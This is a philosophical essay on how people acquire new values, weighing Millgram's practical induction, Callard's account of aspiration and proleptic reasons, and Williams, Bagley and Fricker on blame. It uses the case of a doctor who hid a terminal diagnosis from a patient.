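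The test also leaves unclear who decides what counts as evidence. Abel may be a careful reader who would correct his date for the earth if he found that he had miscounted the generations in Genesis. To call him insensitive to evidence, we have to side with Cain about fossils. We should, since Abel's view is demonstrably false, but then the test relies on our judgment about which methods are good.

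### The agent's own part in the change

Brain surgery that changed a patient's values would not require him to contribute anything to the change. If the difference between conversion and brainwashing is how much a person contributed to her own change, the doctor, who argued with the complaint and thought it over, was clearly converted rather than brainwashed.

The same is true of a man who follows Pascal's advice purely for gain. He finds a church, goes every day and sings loudly. Faulkner cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt for evidence that social pressure alters people's private judgments as well as their behaviour, so the congregation may well change what the man believes. He worked hard to change his beliefs, while the doctor was only trying to get through an unpleasant conversation. The recruit worked hard too, since she wrote her own confessions.

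It seems more relevant to ask whether a person's thinking could have led her to refuse. If the patient had complained that the doctor should have lied to his wife too, the doctor would have considered the complaint and rejected it. At the sanatorium, by contrast, the evening session went on until the recruit agreed. This question makes a better test for adults, but small children can't refuse much of what their parents teach them. A child who learns kindness contributes no more to the lesson than a child who learns contempt, and McDowell relies on this kind of upbringing to open people's eyes to reasons.

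### Deception and threats

The patient was angry with the doctor, but he didn't lie to her and had no power over her. The founder hides deaths from his staff and threatens to dismiss anyone who doubts him. A ban on deception and threats easily separates these cases, and an outsider can often check whether someone has broken it.

It works less well for a remote valley where everybody believes that families from the next valley are worth less than their own. Parents pass this belief on affectionately and sincerely. No child doubts it, so the parents never threaten anyone for doubting. The children have never met anyone from the next valley or heard anyone speak up for them. This looks like indoctrination, though nobody has lied or made a threat.

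Deception can also teach people something. Suppose a hospital hires an actor to play a dying man whose doctors lied to him, and lets a young doctor believe he is a real patient. She is appalled by what he tells her and resolves never to treat a patient that way. When she discovers the trick, she may be annoyed, but she can ask herself whether his complaint would have been fair coming from a real patient. It would have been, so she has no reason to give up her resolution.

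Her case suggests asking whether a person would keep a standard after learning how she came by it. The recruit ought to abandon hers when she learns about the patients who disappeared at night. The first doctor can admit that guilt helped change her mind and still keep her standard, because her guilt has no bearing on whether the decision belonged to her patient. The result is less certain for the children in the valley. Some will drop their contempt when they learn that they only absorbed it from their parents, and others will say that their parents were right. To explain what the second group has missed, we would have to talk about the worth of the people in the next valley. McDowell would expect this, since he thinks that "we have only our own lights to go on".

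Defenders of the prior-value claim cannot avoid the difficulty by counting a new standard as learned only if the person derived it from a value she already held, because the recruit did derive hers from such a value. She relied on her wish to keep her patients alive and on the founder's false figures. Requiring true beliefs as well would exclude her, but not a colleague who had always despised weakness and accepted the founder's harshness for that reason, without believing any of the claims about cures. The founder might have picked him for the job because he despised weakness.

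## Learning a value one does not yet hold

Faulkner thinks nobody can decide to convert. But people often decide to take up something whose appeal they can't yet feel, such as opera or a new branch of medicine, and some come to care about it. Elijah Millgram and Agnes Callard each describe how people can gain a new value through their own reasonable efforts. In Millgram's account, they learn what matters from how things turn out, while in Callard's they work towards a value they only partly understand so far.

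### Learning what matters from experience

In *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, an interview that covers his book *Practical Induction*, Millgram rejects the common assumption that deciding what to do means working out how to get what one wants. He calls "I want it!" a childish reason, a point he credits to the American philosopher John Dewey. A four-year-old may strongly prefer to throw her food, but her parents don't conclude that there is a good reason to throw it. Millgram thinks an adult's desire is also only her opinion about what is important right now, and that it can be wrong.

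A person may get what she wanted and be disappointed, or be pleasantly surprised by something she never wanted. She generalises from such experiences, as someone who has seen a path flood several times after heavy rain concludes that heavy rain floods it. Millgram calls this *practical induction*. Its conclusions are about what is worth pursuing, and she can reach them without already having a goal that they serve. She can also learn faster by first trying the part of a large ambition that she suspects will disappoint her. For example, a student might sit through a few long operations before training as a surgeon.

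Millgram's main example is his own career. He went into philosophy expecting to produce lasting solutions that other people could build on. He found that philosophers mostly take each other's solutions apart. He also learned from experience that proposing solutions and dismantling other people's were both enormously rewarding.

A defender of the prior-value claim can easily reply that Millgram may have discovered a better means to an end he already had. He says that the work was rewarding because it improved his understanding of the problems, and a young man who goes into philosophy presumably wants to understand them already. A more helpful example would be a chemist who takes a job running a factory floor for the higher salary and finds, to her surprise, that she loves getting forty people to work well together.

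### Why fixed ends would not be enough

Millgram argues that people have to learn from experience what is worth caring about, because natural selection could not have given them all the goals they need. A migrating bird lives in an environment that hardly changes. Winter and spring come at the same times every year, so natural selection could give the bird a desire to fly south and later a desire to fly north. Human occupations come and go, as the trade in whale blubber for lamps did, and one person may change occupation several times. Millgram calls creatures like us "serial hyperspecializers". Natural selection could not have equipped the chemist with the goals of a factory manager, and if she could reason only from the ends she brought with her, she could not work out what is worth caring about in her new job. He thinks that philosophers who treat desires as the starting point of all practical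 reasoning are wrong about what kind of creature humans are.

A Humean can answer that fixed ends needn't be as specific as flying south. The chemist also brought a wish for other people's respect and a liking for puzzles, which could guide her in any job. She sees that workers respect managers who keep the line running, so she wants to keep it running. This probably describes many managers. But a manager who wanted this only to gain respect would lose interest in the line if she could get the same respect by faking the figures, and some managers would still care about it.

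The Humean can also say that the chemist grew to like the work through habit, since Sinhababu accepts that people get new desires from habit and the company they keep, without any reasoning. Millgram's argument doesn't exclude this, because a creature that grew fond of whatever it did all day would cope fairly well with changing circumstances. His argument therefore supports the claim that people need new ends better than the claim that they reach them by reasoning.

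We could test whether the chemist is reasoning by looking at how she responds when she learns her experience was unrepresentative. Suppose she enjoyed her first months mainly because she had a funny deputy, who then leaves. If she concludes that she had misjudged the job, she is treating her enjoyment as evidence about it. Someone who had only formed a habit might stop enjoying the work but would have no reason to think she had made a mistake.

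### Whether pleasure is an old value at work

Sinhababu ties delight and disappointment to desire, so he would probably take the chemist's delight as a sign that she already wanted something of this kind.

Sinhababu's view seems most plausible for disappointment, because people are disappointed only if they had hopes. But in the cases that interest Millgram, the person got what she hoped for. A doctor might long to head her department, get the post and find it unfulfilling. Her desire was satisfied, so a failure to satisfy it can't explain her disappointment. Sinhababu would have to suppose that she also wanted something else, perhaps excitement, which the post did not bring.

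To explain pleasant surprises, he would have to suppose an earlier desire that had shown no sign, as he did for Roberta. But sometimes the liking seems to come before the desire. A baby who tastes honey for the first time enjoys it and then wants more. A Humean could reply that her readiness to enjoy sweet things was already a desire for them. But if every readiness to enjoy something counts as a desire, then having a desire no longer requires caring about anything, so a desire of this kind is not a value she already held.

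If everything people learn to pursue were just a new means to pleasure, an end they already had, the chemist should be willing to swap her forty workers for any equally pleasant hobby. Millgram also regards the search for one property that makes everything worthwhile as a typical mistake of philosophers. He treats pleasant surprise as a way of finding out that something is worth pursuing, which leaves open what makes it worth pursuing.

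Someone who sees a heron on a river relies on her eyes to form the belief that it is there, but that belief isn't an instance of an earlier belief about her eyes. Similarly, the chemist relies on her capacity to enjoy things. She need not care about this capacity for its own sake, so by the definitions given earlier it is not a value. Williams could still include it in her motivational set as a pattern of emotional reaction. If people do learn by practical induction, their learning is a counterexample to the prior-value claim, but not necessarily to Williams's view.

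The comparison also raises a difficulty. People can check what they see by touching or measuring it, but it is less clear how they could check what they enjoy. The doctors in the two surveys seemed to learn opposite lessons from clinical experience. Millgram can say that the earlier doctors had learned from a poor sample. When the doctor told a frightened man that he had an ulcer, she saw his face relax and felt she had done well. She saw this many times but rarely saw the months that followed. The patient who came back to confront her was the first to show her what she had been missing, so it makes sense that one visit could outweigh years of practice.

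But one bad experience supports many generalisations. The doctor's unpleasant afternoon fits the conclusion that she should not make patients' decisions for them, but it fits equally well the conclusion that she should hide such secrets better or avoid angry patients. The patient's complaint also did not depend on how the deception had turned out. For practical induction to lead her to her new standard, she had to feel bad about taking the decision from him, not just about his anger or his lost months. We still need to know why she felt bad about that.

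### Aspiration and the music student

Callard defines *aspiration* as "the rational process by which we work to care about" something new (quoted in Katsafanas, 2019, *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*).

Valuing something takes more than believing that it is good. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) adopts the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's account, on which someone who values opera believes that it is good, responds to it emotionally, sees it as giving her reasons to act, and regards these responses as warranted. An aspirant, someone trying to learn to value opera, aims to acquire all four. Callard says that she merely believes that opera is valuable, and that people who know her would be mystified if she went all the way to Germany to hear it.

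Her best-known example involves two students in a music appreciation class. One wants a good grade and would be happy to get it without understanding what people see in music. The other also wants a good grade, but she wants to come to value music for its own sake, which she doesn't yet do. She promises herself chocolate if she listens a little longer, imagines making a dramatic entrance at a concert hall, and pinches herself to stay awake. If someone asks what she expects to get out of the class, she can't give an answer she finds satisfying.

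Callard asks what reason this student has for listening to a symphony. If the student says that music is valuable in itself, she is pretending to love it more than she does. If she says that she wants a good grade, she makes herself sound like the first student. She can't give both reasons, because together they would describe someone who already loves music, and it would be odd for such a person to take a beginners' class. Callard concludes that the student acts on a single reason with two faces. Its *proximate* face is what appeals to her now, such as the grade or the chocolate. Its *distal* face is the value of music as she will appreciate it if she succeeds. Callard calls this a *proleptic* reason, because the student acts in anticipation of a value she does not yet fully grasp.

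The review *Aspiration* in The Philosophers' Magazine explains why learning a value one does not yet hold departs from the usual picture of deliberation. On that picture, a person who acts rationally is trying to fulfil a desire she already has. But the student is trying to develop the desire that is supposed to explain her efforts.

### Endorsing oneself and cultivating oneself

Many philosophers have thought that people shape themselves by approving of some of their motives and rejecting others. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt contrasted an addict who wants to be free of his craving with one who is content to have it. Callard accepts that such *self-endorsement* is real, but argues that it can't produce a new value.

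Suppose a person values only music, friendship and health. She can't fairly test music by asking whether it is valuable, because she will answer as someone who values it. Nor can she ask whether someone who valued only friendship and health ought to value music too, because she isn't that person and the answer has no bearing on what she should value. Checking whether all her values fit together won't help either. Callard says that judging that you ought to *feel* something doesn't even tend to produce the feeling, whereas judging that you ought to *believe* something may amount to believing it. This is a problem for Smith's view that people who reason well tend to acquire the desires they conclude they should have.

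Someone who reaches such a judgment might then try to change herself. Callard calls this *self-cultivation* when a value the person already holds guides the change. She gives herself as an example. She was a vegetarian until she visited relatives in Hungary, who put meat in nearly everything they cooked. She decided that a good guest would not keep refusing their food and would also enjoy it, so she tried to change her tastes as well as her diet. She already valued hospitality, and that value determined both what she should change and why.

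Self-cultivation can transform a life. The philosopher Jean Hampton described an investment banker who had wanted since his teens to be a clown. His parents discouraged him, and he worked in computers and then on Wall Street before resigning to enroll in clown school. Callard observes that the banker had little to learn about what he valued, since he had wanted to be a clown all along.

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, compared committing oneself to a goal with making a promise. A father who promises his son fireworks may acquire a duty to provide them, even if the promise was foolish. Raz thought that a person who embraces a goal similarly gives her later self new reasons. Callard asks why the earlier self should have this authority. When someone resolves to give up smoking, his earlier self has a good claim to authority because he decided calmly, while his later self will be resisting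 a craving. The earlier self of someone acquiring a new value has no such advantage. She merely came first, and if that gave her authority, a still earlier self would have more.

### Why the earlier self answers to the later one

Callard answers the dilemma about acquiring values by reversing the authority of the two selves. She explains the idea with a disagreement over whether the goodness of actions depends on the goodness of intentions, or the reverse. Some followers of Kant hold that an action is good because it comes from a good intention. Some followers of Aristotle hold that an intention is good because people of good character have it, and that their character is good because it leads them to act well.

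In the same way, we can assess both the student and the music lover she may become. For Callard, the music lover comes first, because the student listens well or badly by the music lover's standards, even though she can't yet say what they are. The student hopes that the person she is trying to be would approve of her, rather than approving of that person in advance. The two selves are therefore connected, which meets the Continuity Requirement, and the new value doesn't depend on the old ones, which meets the Novelty Requirement.

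Callard adapts the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who have to rebuild their boat at sea. Philosophers often use the image to suggest that people can only repair the outlook they have. Callard replies that the sailors must replace each plank while on board, but the new planks need not have the same shape as the old ones, so the sailors could gradually turn a rowing boat into a warship.

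She distinguishes this from making a vague end specific. Someone who wants an entertaining evening may not know whether to go dancing or watch a film at home, but they know they won't enjoy either with work left to do, so they finish it first and know why. When the music student buys a bus pass to get to class, she is unsure even about that, because she doesn't fully know why she is taking the class. She also can't tell whether she is making progress, and has to rely on the judgment of people who already love music.

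According to Callard, the student's present desires and her dim idea of music cause her to practise, and the practice causes her later appreciation. The later appreciation does not cause anything that came before it, but it does explain why her earlier reasons were good ones. Similarly, we judge a rehearsal by how well it prepares for the performance, though the performance can't cause the rehearsal. Unlike the student, however, actors usually know what a good performance would be. Callard offers no general proof that what comes later can supply the standard for what comes before. She argues that people do create themselves in this way and that no other account escapes the dilemma, so we should accept that it is possible unless someone shows otherwise.

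Callard argues that music's value can't explain what guides the student without reference to her future self, even though music was valuable long before she enrolled. Pinching yourself to stay awake is normally a sign that you don't appreciate music. It counts as a response to music's value only because the student does it in order to listen one day without pinching, so we still have to refer to what she is trying to become.

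But some people never become what they are trying to be. One of Callard's main examples is Alcibiades, the politician in Plato's *Symposium*, who feels ashamed of his life whenever he listens to Socrates and goes back to it as soon as he leaves. Wolfson (2024) points out in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* that Alcibiades never becomes a lover of wisdom. If he was nonetheless an aspirant, he must have answered to the person he was *trying* to become, since that later self never existed. This makes it even clearer that Callard needs no backward causation, but it raises the question of which imagined selves have authority over a person.

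The recruit at the sanatorium also tried to live up to a future self, one who would never comfort a patient. Callard argues that people can aspire only to what is really good. On her view, a would-be gangster is merely ambitious, because being a gangster has no value of its own for him to learn. In *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, Thomason (2019) worries that this makes the account too moralistic, citing Motörhead, whose singer said they would be the dirtiest rock and roll band in the world. The band could have worked hard at this, and there may have been something good in it to learn. If Callard is right, though, we can't tell whether the recruit is aspiring from how hard or sincerely she tries, because we first have to decide whether harshness towards the sick has any value.

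### Whether the student's reason is unusual

Katsafanas thinks Callard creates her puzzle by looking for one desire that explains years of effort. She argues that a weak desire to listen to music could explain why someone listens to some, but not why they would try to want it more. He replies that people rarely act on a single desire. He used to detest running, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge, so he kept at it in the hope of coming to enjoy it. Running got easier, and he discovered new things to like about it, such as holding himself to a course despite the pain. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, but those reasons changed.

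Callard could say that Katsafanas was cultivating himself, since running served things he already valued, and this seems right about how he started. But his pleasure in continuing despite the pain was apparently new, and he found it by running, much as Millgram would expect. So his example supports the claim that people can gain new values, but weakens the claim that they need a special kind of reason to do it.

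A second objection concerns how Callard counts reasons. She infers that the student has one reason with two faces because the grade and the love of music can't simply be added together. Katsafanas points out that other motives combine in the same way. A skilled athlete wants both to win and to face opponents who might beat him. He could put stones in his socks if he wanted only difficulty, or play against children if he wanted only to win. Instead he has one reason, to seek hard but beatable opponents, and nobody finds it mysterious. Callard can answer that the athlete already understands both things he wants, whereas the student doesn't yet understand music, but her case then depends entirely on that lack of understanding.

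Katsafanas thinks the student knows enough. She can say that music seems valuable to her, though not why, and that people she respects love it. Most people understand their aims only partly. Someone may know that she is arguing with a friend about who was at fault but not notice her own jealousy, and she still argues intentionally. Wolfson makes a similar point about a person who wants to try liver and onions. The person doesn't know what the dish is like until she has eaten it, but we don't need a new theory of reasons to explain why she orders it.

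According to Wolfson, Callard credits the student with a partial grasp of music's value and then treats it as no grasp at all. He suggests instead that a piece of music may once have absorbed her, or both baffled and intrigued her, and that she wants to find out what she was missing. When her enthusiasm fades, she reminds herself of what made her enrol. On this description she already has a perfectly good reason, and it is a learner's reason, not a faint version of the one a music lover would give. If she instead feels no attraction to music and only guilt about not liking it, as Callard's own description suggests to him, then her reason is that she is dissatisfied with herself, which is also a reason she already has.

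In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard (2016) concludes that reasons for learning to value something are not internal in Williams's sense, because such learning isn't a way of satisfying the values one already has. She compares Anne and Sue, who enjoy music equally. Sue is content with this, but Anne wants to appreciate music more, so only Anne has a reason to take a music class. Wolfson replies that Anne's discontent is already part of her motivational set, so a follower of Williams can trace her reason to it.

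The critics seem right that the student has an ordinary reason to enrol, but it doesn't follow that she already held the value she ends up with. Someone can be curious about whether fugues are worth hearing without caring about fugues, and a love of fugues isn't a kind of curiosity. Callard's reversal also explains why a student who stops once she can hum along would have fallen short of what she was trying to learn, even if she couldn't say how. Her present reasons may not explain this, because she may have satisfied her curiosity by then.

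### The doctor as a learner

The doctor wasn't aspiring to anything when her patient came back to confront her, and people can change a good deal without aspiring. Thomason imagines someone who exercises early in the morning because she has no other free time. She starts waking early on other days too and finds that she gets more done. Then somebody calls her a morning person, and she realises it is true. She can say what is good about mornings, but she never set out to love them.

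Callard's view allows for the doctor's case, since she accepts that an accidental experience is sometimes enough to explain a new value. In a passage Thomason quotes, she adds that people often find they have been aspiring for a while without deciding to. She also holds that an aspiration can begin with something that happens to a person, such as a job that takes them to Osaka, where the food is extraordinary.

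Her account therefore fits the months after the confrontation better than the confrontation itself. When the doctor turns back from the door and talks to her patient before she talks to his wife, she acts like someone who respects his decisions, although telling him still feels cruel. She doesn't know whether she told him too much or too quickly, so she asks a nurse who is better at these conversations. She may also rely on motives she already has, such as dread of another angry visit. But unlike a colleague who had only this dread, she would keep trying after patients stopped complaining.

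Callard observes that someone who is trying to become kind and then acts unkindly tends to worry about her own progress when she should be attending to the person she has hurt. The doctor might likewise wonder how respectful she is being while she sits with a man who has just learned that he is dying. Thomason adds that trying to appreciate something is hard to tell apart from pretending to, even for the person doing it. Once disclosure became the norm, doctors had good reason to seem to care about patients' rights, and some who thought they were learning to care may only have convinced themselves that they did.

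An aspirant needs a first glimpse of the value, and Callard says little about how people get one. Wolfson thinks this is the interesting question. It is the hard part of the doctor's story, because the complaint meant nothing to her at first. Once she dimly sees that the decision belonged to her patient, she can work at seeing it better, but by then she has already taken the step that the prior-value claim is meant to explain.

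Callard's reversal also gives the doctor no special authority to condemn the ulcer story. The student can be judged by the music lover's standards because she is trying to become that person. When the doctor told her patient that he had an ulcer, she wasn't trying to become someone who leaves such decisions to patients. If she is right to condemn what she did, it must be because of what she owed him.

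## The view that criticism can create the commitment

The doctor learned what she owed her patient from the patient himself. He accused her of making decisions that were his, as though she should have known better, rather than inviting her to consider whether patients might have a claim to make them. If none of her values covered the ulcer story, he assumed she held a value that she didn't. Some philosophers think that treating a person as though she already cares about something can help make her care about it.

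People do this outside blame too. Tsai (2017), in *Respect and the Efficacy of Blame*, describes a parent who hands his teenage son the car keys and says he trusts him, though he doesn't fully. The son may become more trustworthy as a result. A supervisor may take a graduate student's objections as seriously as those of a philosopher she greatly admires, which helps the student become a better philosopher. Tsai calls such treatment *proleptic*, the word Callard uses for reasons that anticipate a value.

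### Williams on blame and the wish for respect

Williams needed such an account because his theory of reasons seems to make a lot of blame false. Blaming the doctor for lying roughly means telling her that she had a reason not to lie. If none of her existing motivations supported telling the truth, Williams has to say that she had no such reason.

Williams offers a solution in *Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame*, which Bagley (2017) quotes at length in *Properly Proleptic Blame*. Most people want the respect of those they respect. If the doctor respects her patient, she learns from his blame that someone whose respect she wants expects doctors to leave such decisions to patients. This gives her a reason to do so, which she may not have had when she lied. Williams calls this the *proleptic mechanism* of blame. He thinks that at its best it gradually draws people into a community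 that deliberates together, where otherwise one group might have to control another by threats.

Tsai uses an example to show whom this mechanism can affect. A man barges into a colleague's office without knocking, and she blames him for ignoring her privacy. If he already values privacy, she only has to remind him. If he values it too little, or hadn't realised that it mattered here, she has to convince him. If he doesn't care about privacy at all but wants her, or others who may hear about it, to think well of him, her blame can still influence him through that wish. If he cares about none of these things, her blame probably won't change him.

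A defender of the prior-value claim will say that the doctor already valued people running their own lives and hadn't realised that this mattered on the ward. If criticism created her commitment, she must have been more like the man who cares only about his colleague's opinion. But a general wish for respect would not have been enough, because most doctors in 1960 preferred not to tell, and she could have kept her colleagues' respect by going on as before. She must have wanted this patient's respect in particular. That is quite plausible, since she had lied to him out of kindness and probably hoped he thought well of her.

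### Whether the new standard is an instance of that wish

The doctor already wanted respect before the patient complained, so Williams's explanation of her new motive relies on an earlier one. The defender could therefore say that her new standard came from a value she already held, her wish for respect.

This would be right if she now tells patients the truth to keep the respect of people like him. Her policy would be new, but she would still be judging herself by what people she respects think of her. If she now asks whether a decision belonged to her patient, she is judging herself by something other than their respect. The wish for respect could also have led her to the opposite standard. If a patient's wife had been furious with her for letting the truth slip, she might have resolved to lie more carefully. A wish that could have led to either standard may cause a person to adopt one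 of them, but that doesn't make the standard an instance of the wish.

The defender might reply that the doctor wanted to *deserve* respect, which she couldn't do by pretending. But that desire is close to wanting to do what is right, whatever that is, and it explains just as little about why she came to think that patients should decide.

Bagley raises a difficulty for accounts that rely on the doctor's wish for her patient's respect. If the wish only caused her to change, we still need to know whether she changed for a reason. If she could already have reasoned her way to the patient's point, the wish only gave her an incentive to think, as a promise of ice cream might have. If she couldn't have, the wish changed her much as a bump on the head might. Either way, his blame didn't change her mind by communicating his reasons to her.

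### Margaret and Henry

Bagley looks for a kind of blame that does more than this, and finds an example in E. M. Forster's novel *Howards End*. Henry Wilcox, a rich businessman, won't let his wife Margaret and her sister Helen spend one night together in a house that his first wife loved. Helen is pregnant and unmarried. Henry himself had a mistress during his first marriage, and Margaret has forgiven him for it. She demands that he admit he has done what Helen has done. He stammers that the cases are different but can't say how, then accuses her of blackmail and refuses again. The next time she sees him, she tells him she is leaving.

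Bagley calls Margaret's anger *addressed* blame. She wants Henry himself to appreciate what he has ignored, and it hurts her that he doesn't. She is also hostile to him. Bagley argues that it is hard to justify the concern and the hostility together:

1. Suppose that no sound deliberation from Henry's attitudes would lead him to see that he is being cruel and unfair. Williams calls such a person a *hard case*. Margaret can't reason with him, and if she keeps longing for him to understand, she gives him power over her. It would make more sense to feel contempt and leave.
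2. Suppose instead that sound deliberation would lead him to see it. He has then made a mistake because he is ignorant, confused or not in control of himself. Margaret could correct it by informing him or helping him to calm down, so she has no need to be hostile.
3. If Henry must be in one of these two positions, blame like Margaret's is never appropriate.
4. But her blame does seem appropriate, so Henry may be in some other position.

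Bagley argues that if Margaret were hostile because Henry deserves it, his stubbornness should have made her angrier. Instead, she stops being angry once she concludes that he won't change. Saying that Henry is at fault for not thinking harder brings the dilemma back, because we can then ask whether sound deliberation would have led him to think harder. A critic who thinks all such anger is misguided could still accept the third step and reject the fourth. For that critic, Margaret's case would show only that people often get angry when it makes no sense.

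Bagley's solution is that Henry's values are too vague to settle the matter. Henry cares about his authority, his family and treating people humanely, but he has never worked out what these require when they conflict. He could reason soundly to Margaret's conclusion or to the opposite one. Bagley compares this with the word "bald". Some men count as bald wherever we draw the line, some never do, and for others it depends on the line. Similarly, a consideration definitely gives Henry a reason only if it does so on every acceptable way of making his values precise. Only some of these ways make Helen's situation a reason for him to let her stay.

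Bagley borrows the idea of making values precise from Richardson, but he thinks people often do it in retrospect. A person finds herself responding in a certain way, presumes that the response is right if her values allow it, and then interprets her values to fit. Improvising musicians similarly discover the theme as they play. Henry recoils from Margaret first and works out afterwards that she is blackmailing him. Bagley says this may not be rationalisation, though it looks like it, because there may have been no settled fact about Henry's values for him to misrepresent. If the evening light had made him really look at his wife, he might have given way and been equally true to himself.

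Margaret's blame forces Henry to decide where he stands. Bagley describes such blame as both an invitation and a warning. Margaret cares about his answer because he could still accept her point, and she is hostile because he could reject it. Until he answers, she can't treat him as the husband she loves, but she isn't ready to give up on him.

### The doctor's unsettled values

The doctor's aim of caring for her patients allowed her either to spare them bad news or to tell them. On Bagley's account, her patient demanded that she settle which of these caring required. She felt ashamed, took her shame to be appropriate, and came to think that care includes letting patients decide. Bagley adds to Richardson's account an explanation of why the doctor made her aim more specific then, and how another person could help bring this about without simply manipulating her.

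Bagley would answer Callard's dilemma by denying that the doctor chose on a whim. She responded to the patient and then made sense of her response by reconsidering what she valued, rather than picking arbitrarily between two options. Bagley accepts that nobody can be the ultimate *cause* of what she is, but thinks a person can determine what counts as a reason for her. His view explains well how the change could have been the doctor's own, but it doesn't show that she changed for the better. Henry's refusal was just as much his own, and if the doctor had dismissed her patient as ungrateful, she too would have been settling what she valued.

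The doctor's history creates a further difficulty. She had told the ulcer story for years, and each time it had seemed right. If people interpret their values to fit their responses, each telling should have made her more committed to sparing patients. By the time this patient complained, she might have been close to a hard case. Bagley can reply that earlier responses constrain her only by default, so she can give some of them up. But she would still need a reason to trust what she felt that afternoon over what she had felt for years. Perhaps she had always asked herself how to comfort a frightened man, and nobody had made her consider whether she was taking a decision away from him. If so, she needed a critic to raise that question, because more practice would only have taught her more about how to comfort patients.

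Bagley's account partly supports the prior-value claim, because the criticism he describes can't lead the doctor to a standard that her old values rule out on every reading. But if Bagley is right, those values had not settled the matter in the patient's favour before the patient spoke, and she settled it partly because he blamed her.

### Blame as a way to reach a shared understanding

Fricker (2014), in *What's the Point of Blame?*, gives the wish for respect a more limited role. In her main example, your neighbours promise to look after your dog, and you come home to find that they never walked him. You tell them, with feeling, that they have let him down. They might be sorry only because you now refuse to water their plants, but you want them to feel remorse, which Fricker describes as a painful perception of the wrong they have done. If they feel it, they come to understand what happened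 more as you do, and they may then start to act on reasons that you recognise.

If the people you criticize don't yet see any reason to have acted differently, their wish for your respect may get them to question what they did. Bagley could object that this is still only an incentive to think, but an incentive may be what the doctor needed. If she listened to her patient for an hour because she wanted him to think well of her, what he said could still have convinced her.

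In *Minimalist Blame*, a draft lecture, Fricker (2025) illustrates this kind of blame with Jane Austen's *Emma*. At a picnic, Emma makes a cruel joke about Miss Bates, who has known her since she was a baby. When Mr Knightley asks how she could be so unfeeling, Emma blushes, tries to laugh it off and says that Miss Bates probably didn't understand. He replies that Miss Bates understood perfectly. Emma protests that Miss Bates is ridiculous as well as good. Knightley agrees, and says that he would overlook the joke if Miss Bates were rich. But she is poor and likely to become poorer, and others will follow Emma's example in how they treat her. Emma ends up asking herself how she could have been so cruel.

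Knightley concedes what is true in Emma's defence, as the doctor's patient did when he granted that the secret may have spared him some bad weeks. Fricker thinks good critics have to do this. People who have been wronged have some authority about what happened to them, but they can exaggerate, so they should be ready to listen and perhaps to change their minds. She credits the philosopher Victoria McGeer with emphasising that blame should be a dialogue.

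Emma is an easier case than the doctor, though. She blushes at once, which suggests that she already thought people should be kind to someone like Miss Bates. Knightley gets her to take seriously a standard she had been ignoring, whereas the doctor couldn't see at first what her patient was complaining about. We also can't separate Emma's remorse in this scene from her distress that Knightley, of all people, now thinks badly of her.

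Fricker used to think that a critic had to show some feeling to get the wrongdoer's attention. In the lecture she says that accusation is enough, because it stings to have someone find fault with you and expect an answer. If so, the patient could have confronted the doctor calmly, as long as he made it clear that he held her responsible.

McGeer argues in *Scaffolding Agency* (2019) that people can respond to moral reasons partly because others hold them to account. On this view, a critic who treats the doctor as able to see the point, and expects her to answer, helps her to develop and keep that ability. In the weeks after the confrontation, the doctor might picture the patient's face whenever she is about to go to a wife first, which might keep her attention on a claim she would otherwise overlook. Such support helps to explain how an unsteady new standard could survive. But it would support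 any standard that people held her to, and her colleagues' expectations had helped to keep her telling the ulcer story for years.

### When effective blame is troubling

Tsai concludes that blame is more worrying when it works on someone whose moral outlook was very different from the critic's. It then begins to resemble manipulation or coercion, and leaves what he calls a "moral residue". His office example suggests why. A man who values privacy changes because his colleague reminds him of it, but if he cares only about her opinion, he changes because she can withhold something else he wants. Tsai also points out that people who think the blame is unfair often become resentful and don't change as the critic hoped. A critic therefore usually needs to offer a reason the other person can accept, as well as apply pressure.

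Fricker shares the worry about power. She describes a religious patriarch who believes his daughters should not be educated and blames one of them for wanting to be. If she cares what he thinks of her, he may get her to adopt reasons that go against her own interests. Treating people as though they already have some quality can also make them worse. Fricker warns that a parent who calls a boy hateful because he briefly hates his little sister may help to make the feeling last.

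The doctor's patient had little power over her. If the head of her department had made the same complaint, she would have had to consider her career, and she might not have known whether she agreed with him or was only afraid of him. Her patient told her what he thought she had taken from him, and she could answer him and consider whether he was right, both then and after he had gone. These facts make it less likely that she adopted her new standard only under pressure, though they don't prove that the standard is correct.

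### Verdicts and lessons

In 1967 the philosopher Michael Scriven, writing about how to evaluate school courses, distinguished *summative* from *formative* evaluation, terms that teachers now use widely. Summative evaluation judges finished work, while formative evaluation helps someone improve work in progress. Criticism of conduct can take either form. "You wronged me" is summative, and "Ask your next patient how much he wants to know" is formative.

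Formative criticism seems fairer to someone who didn't know better. In Fricker's example, a cookery teacher who tells a pupil that she puts too much salt in her sauces isn't blaming her unless he says it accusingly. Perhaps the patient should likewise have advised the doctor without accusation.

But a teacher can usually count on an aim the pupil already has. The pupil wants to cook well, so she has a reason to use less salt. The doctor wanted to keep her patients calm, and the best advice for that aim might have been to hide the truth more carefully. The patient's accusation raised the question of whether a deception that succeeded by her own standards was still open to criticism. She had to see that it was before she could learn what he had to teach.

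The accusation "You had no right" wouldn't have taught her much by itself, because she could have concluded that her fault was telling his wife, or letting him find out. He helped her improve by explaining which decisions she had taken from him, so his complaint was both summative and formative. The lesson alone would have left out that he was the person she had wronged. Bagley makes a similar point about Margaret, who wants to confront Henry rather than correct him.

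### Blaming someone for breaking a standard she did not hold

It may still seem unfair to accuse the doctor. If she didn't hold the standard when she told the ulcer story, the patient was blaming her for not meeting an expectation she didn't know about. Fricker accepts a version of this objection. She thinks it is inappropriate to blame people who could not have understood the moral significance of their actions because their culture didn't yet offer the ideas they needed.

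Most of the doctor's colleagues would have approved of the lie, but most of the public would not, and she could easily have known about this disagreement. It is less clear that she had met the idea that patients are *entitled* to decide, which is different from the opinion that telling them is usually better. She was therefore probably less to blame than a doctor who told the same lie in 1980, but it was not unreasonable to ask her to answer for it.

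A person can also break a standard that she doesn't hold. A foreign driver who speeds because she hasn't noticed the limit is still breaking it, although we judge her less harshly than someone who ignores it on purpose. The patient could therefore accuse the doctor of wronging him without claiming that she had known it was wrong. It would have been unfair to accuse her of knowingly treating his decisions with contempt. He didn't have to know before he spoke whether she had acted knowingly, since he could find out from how she answered.

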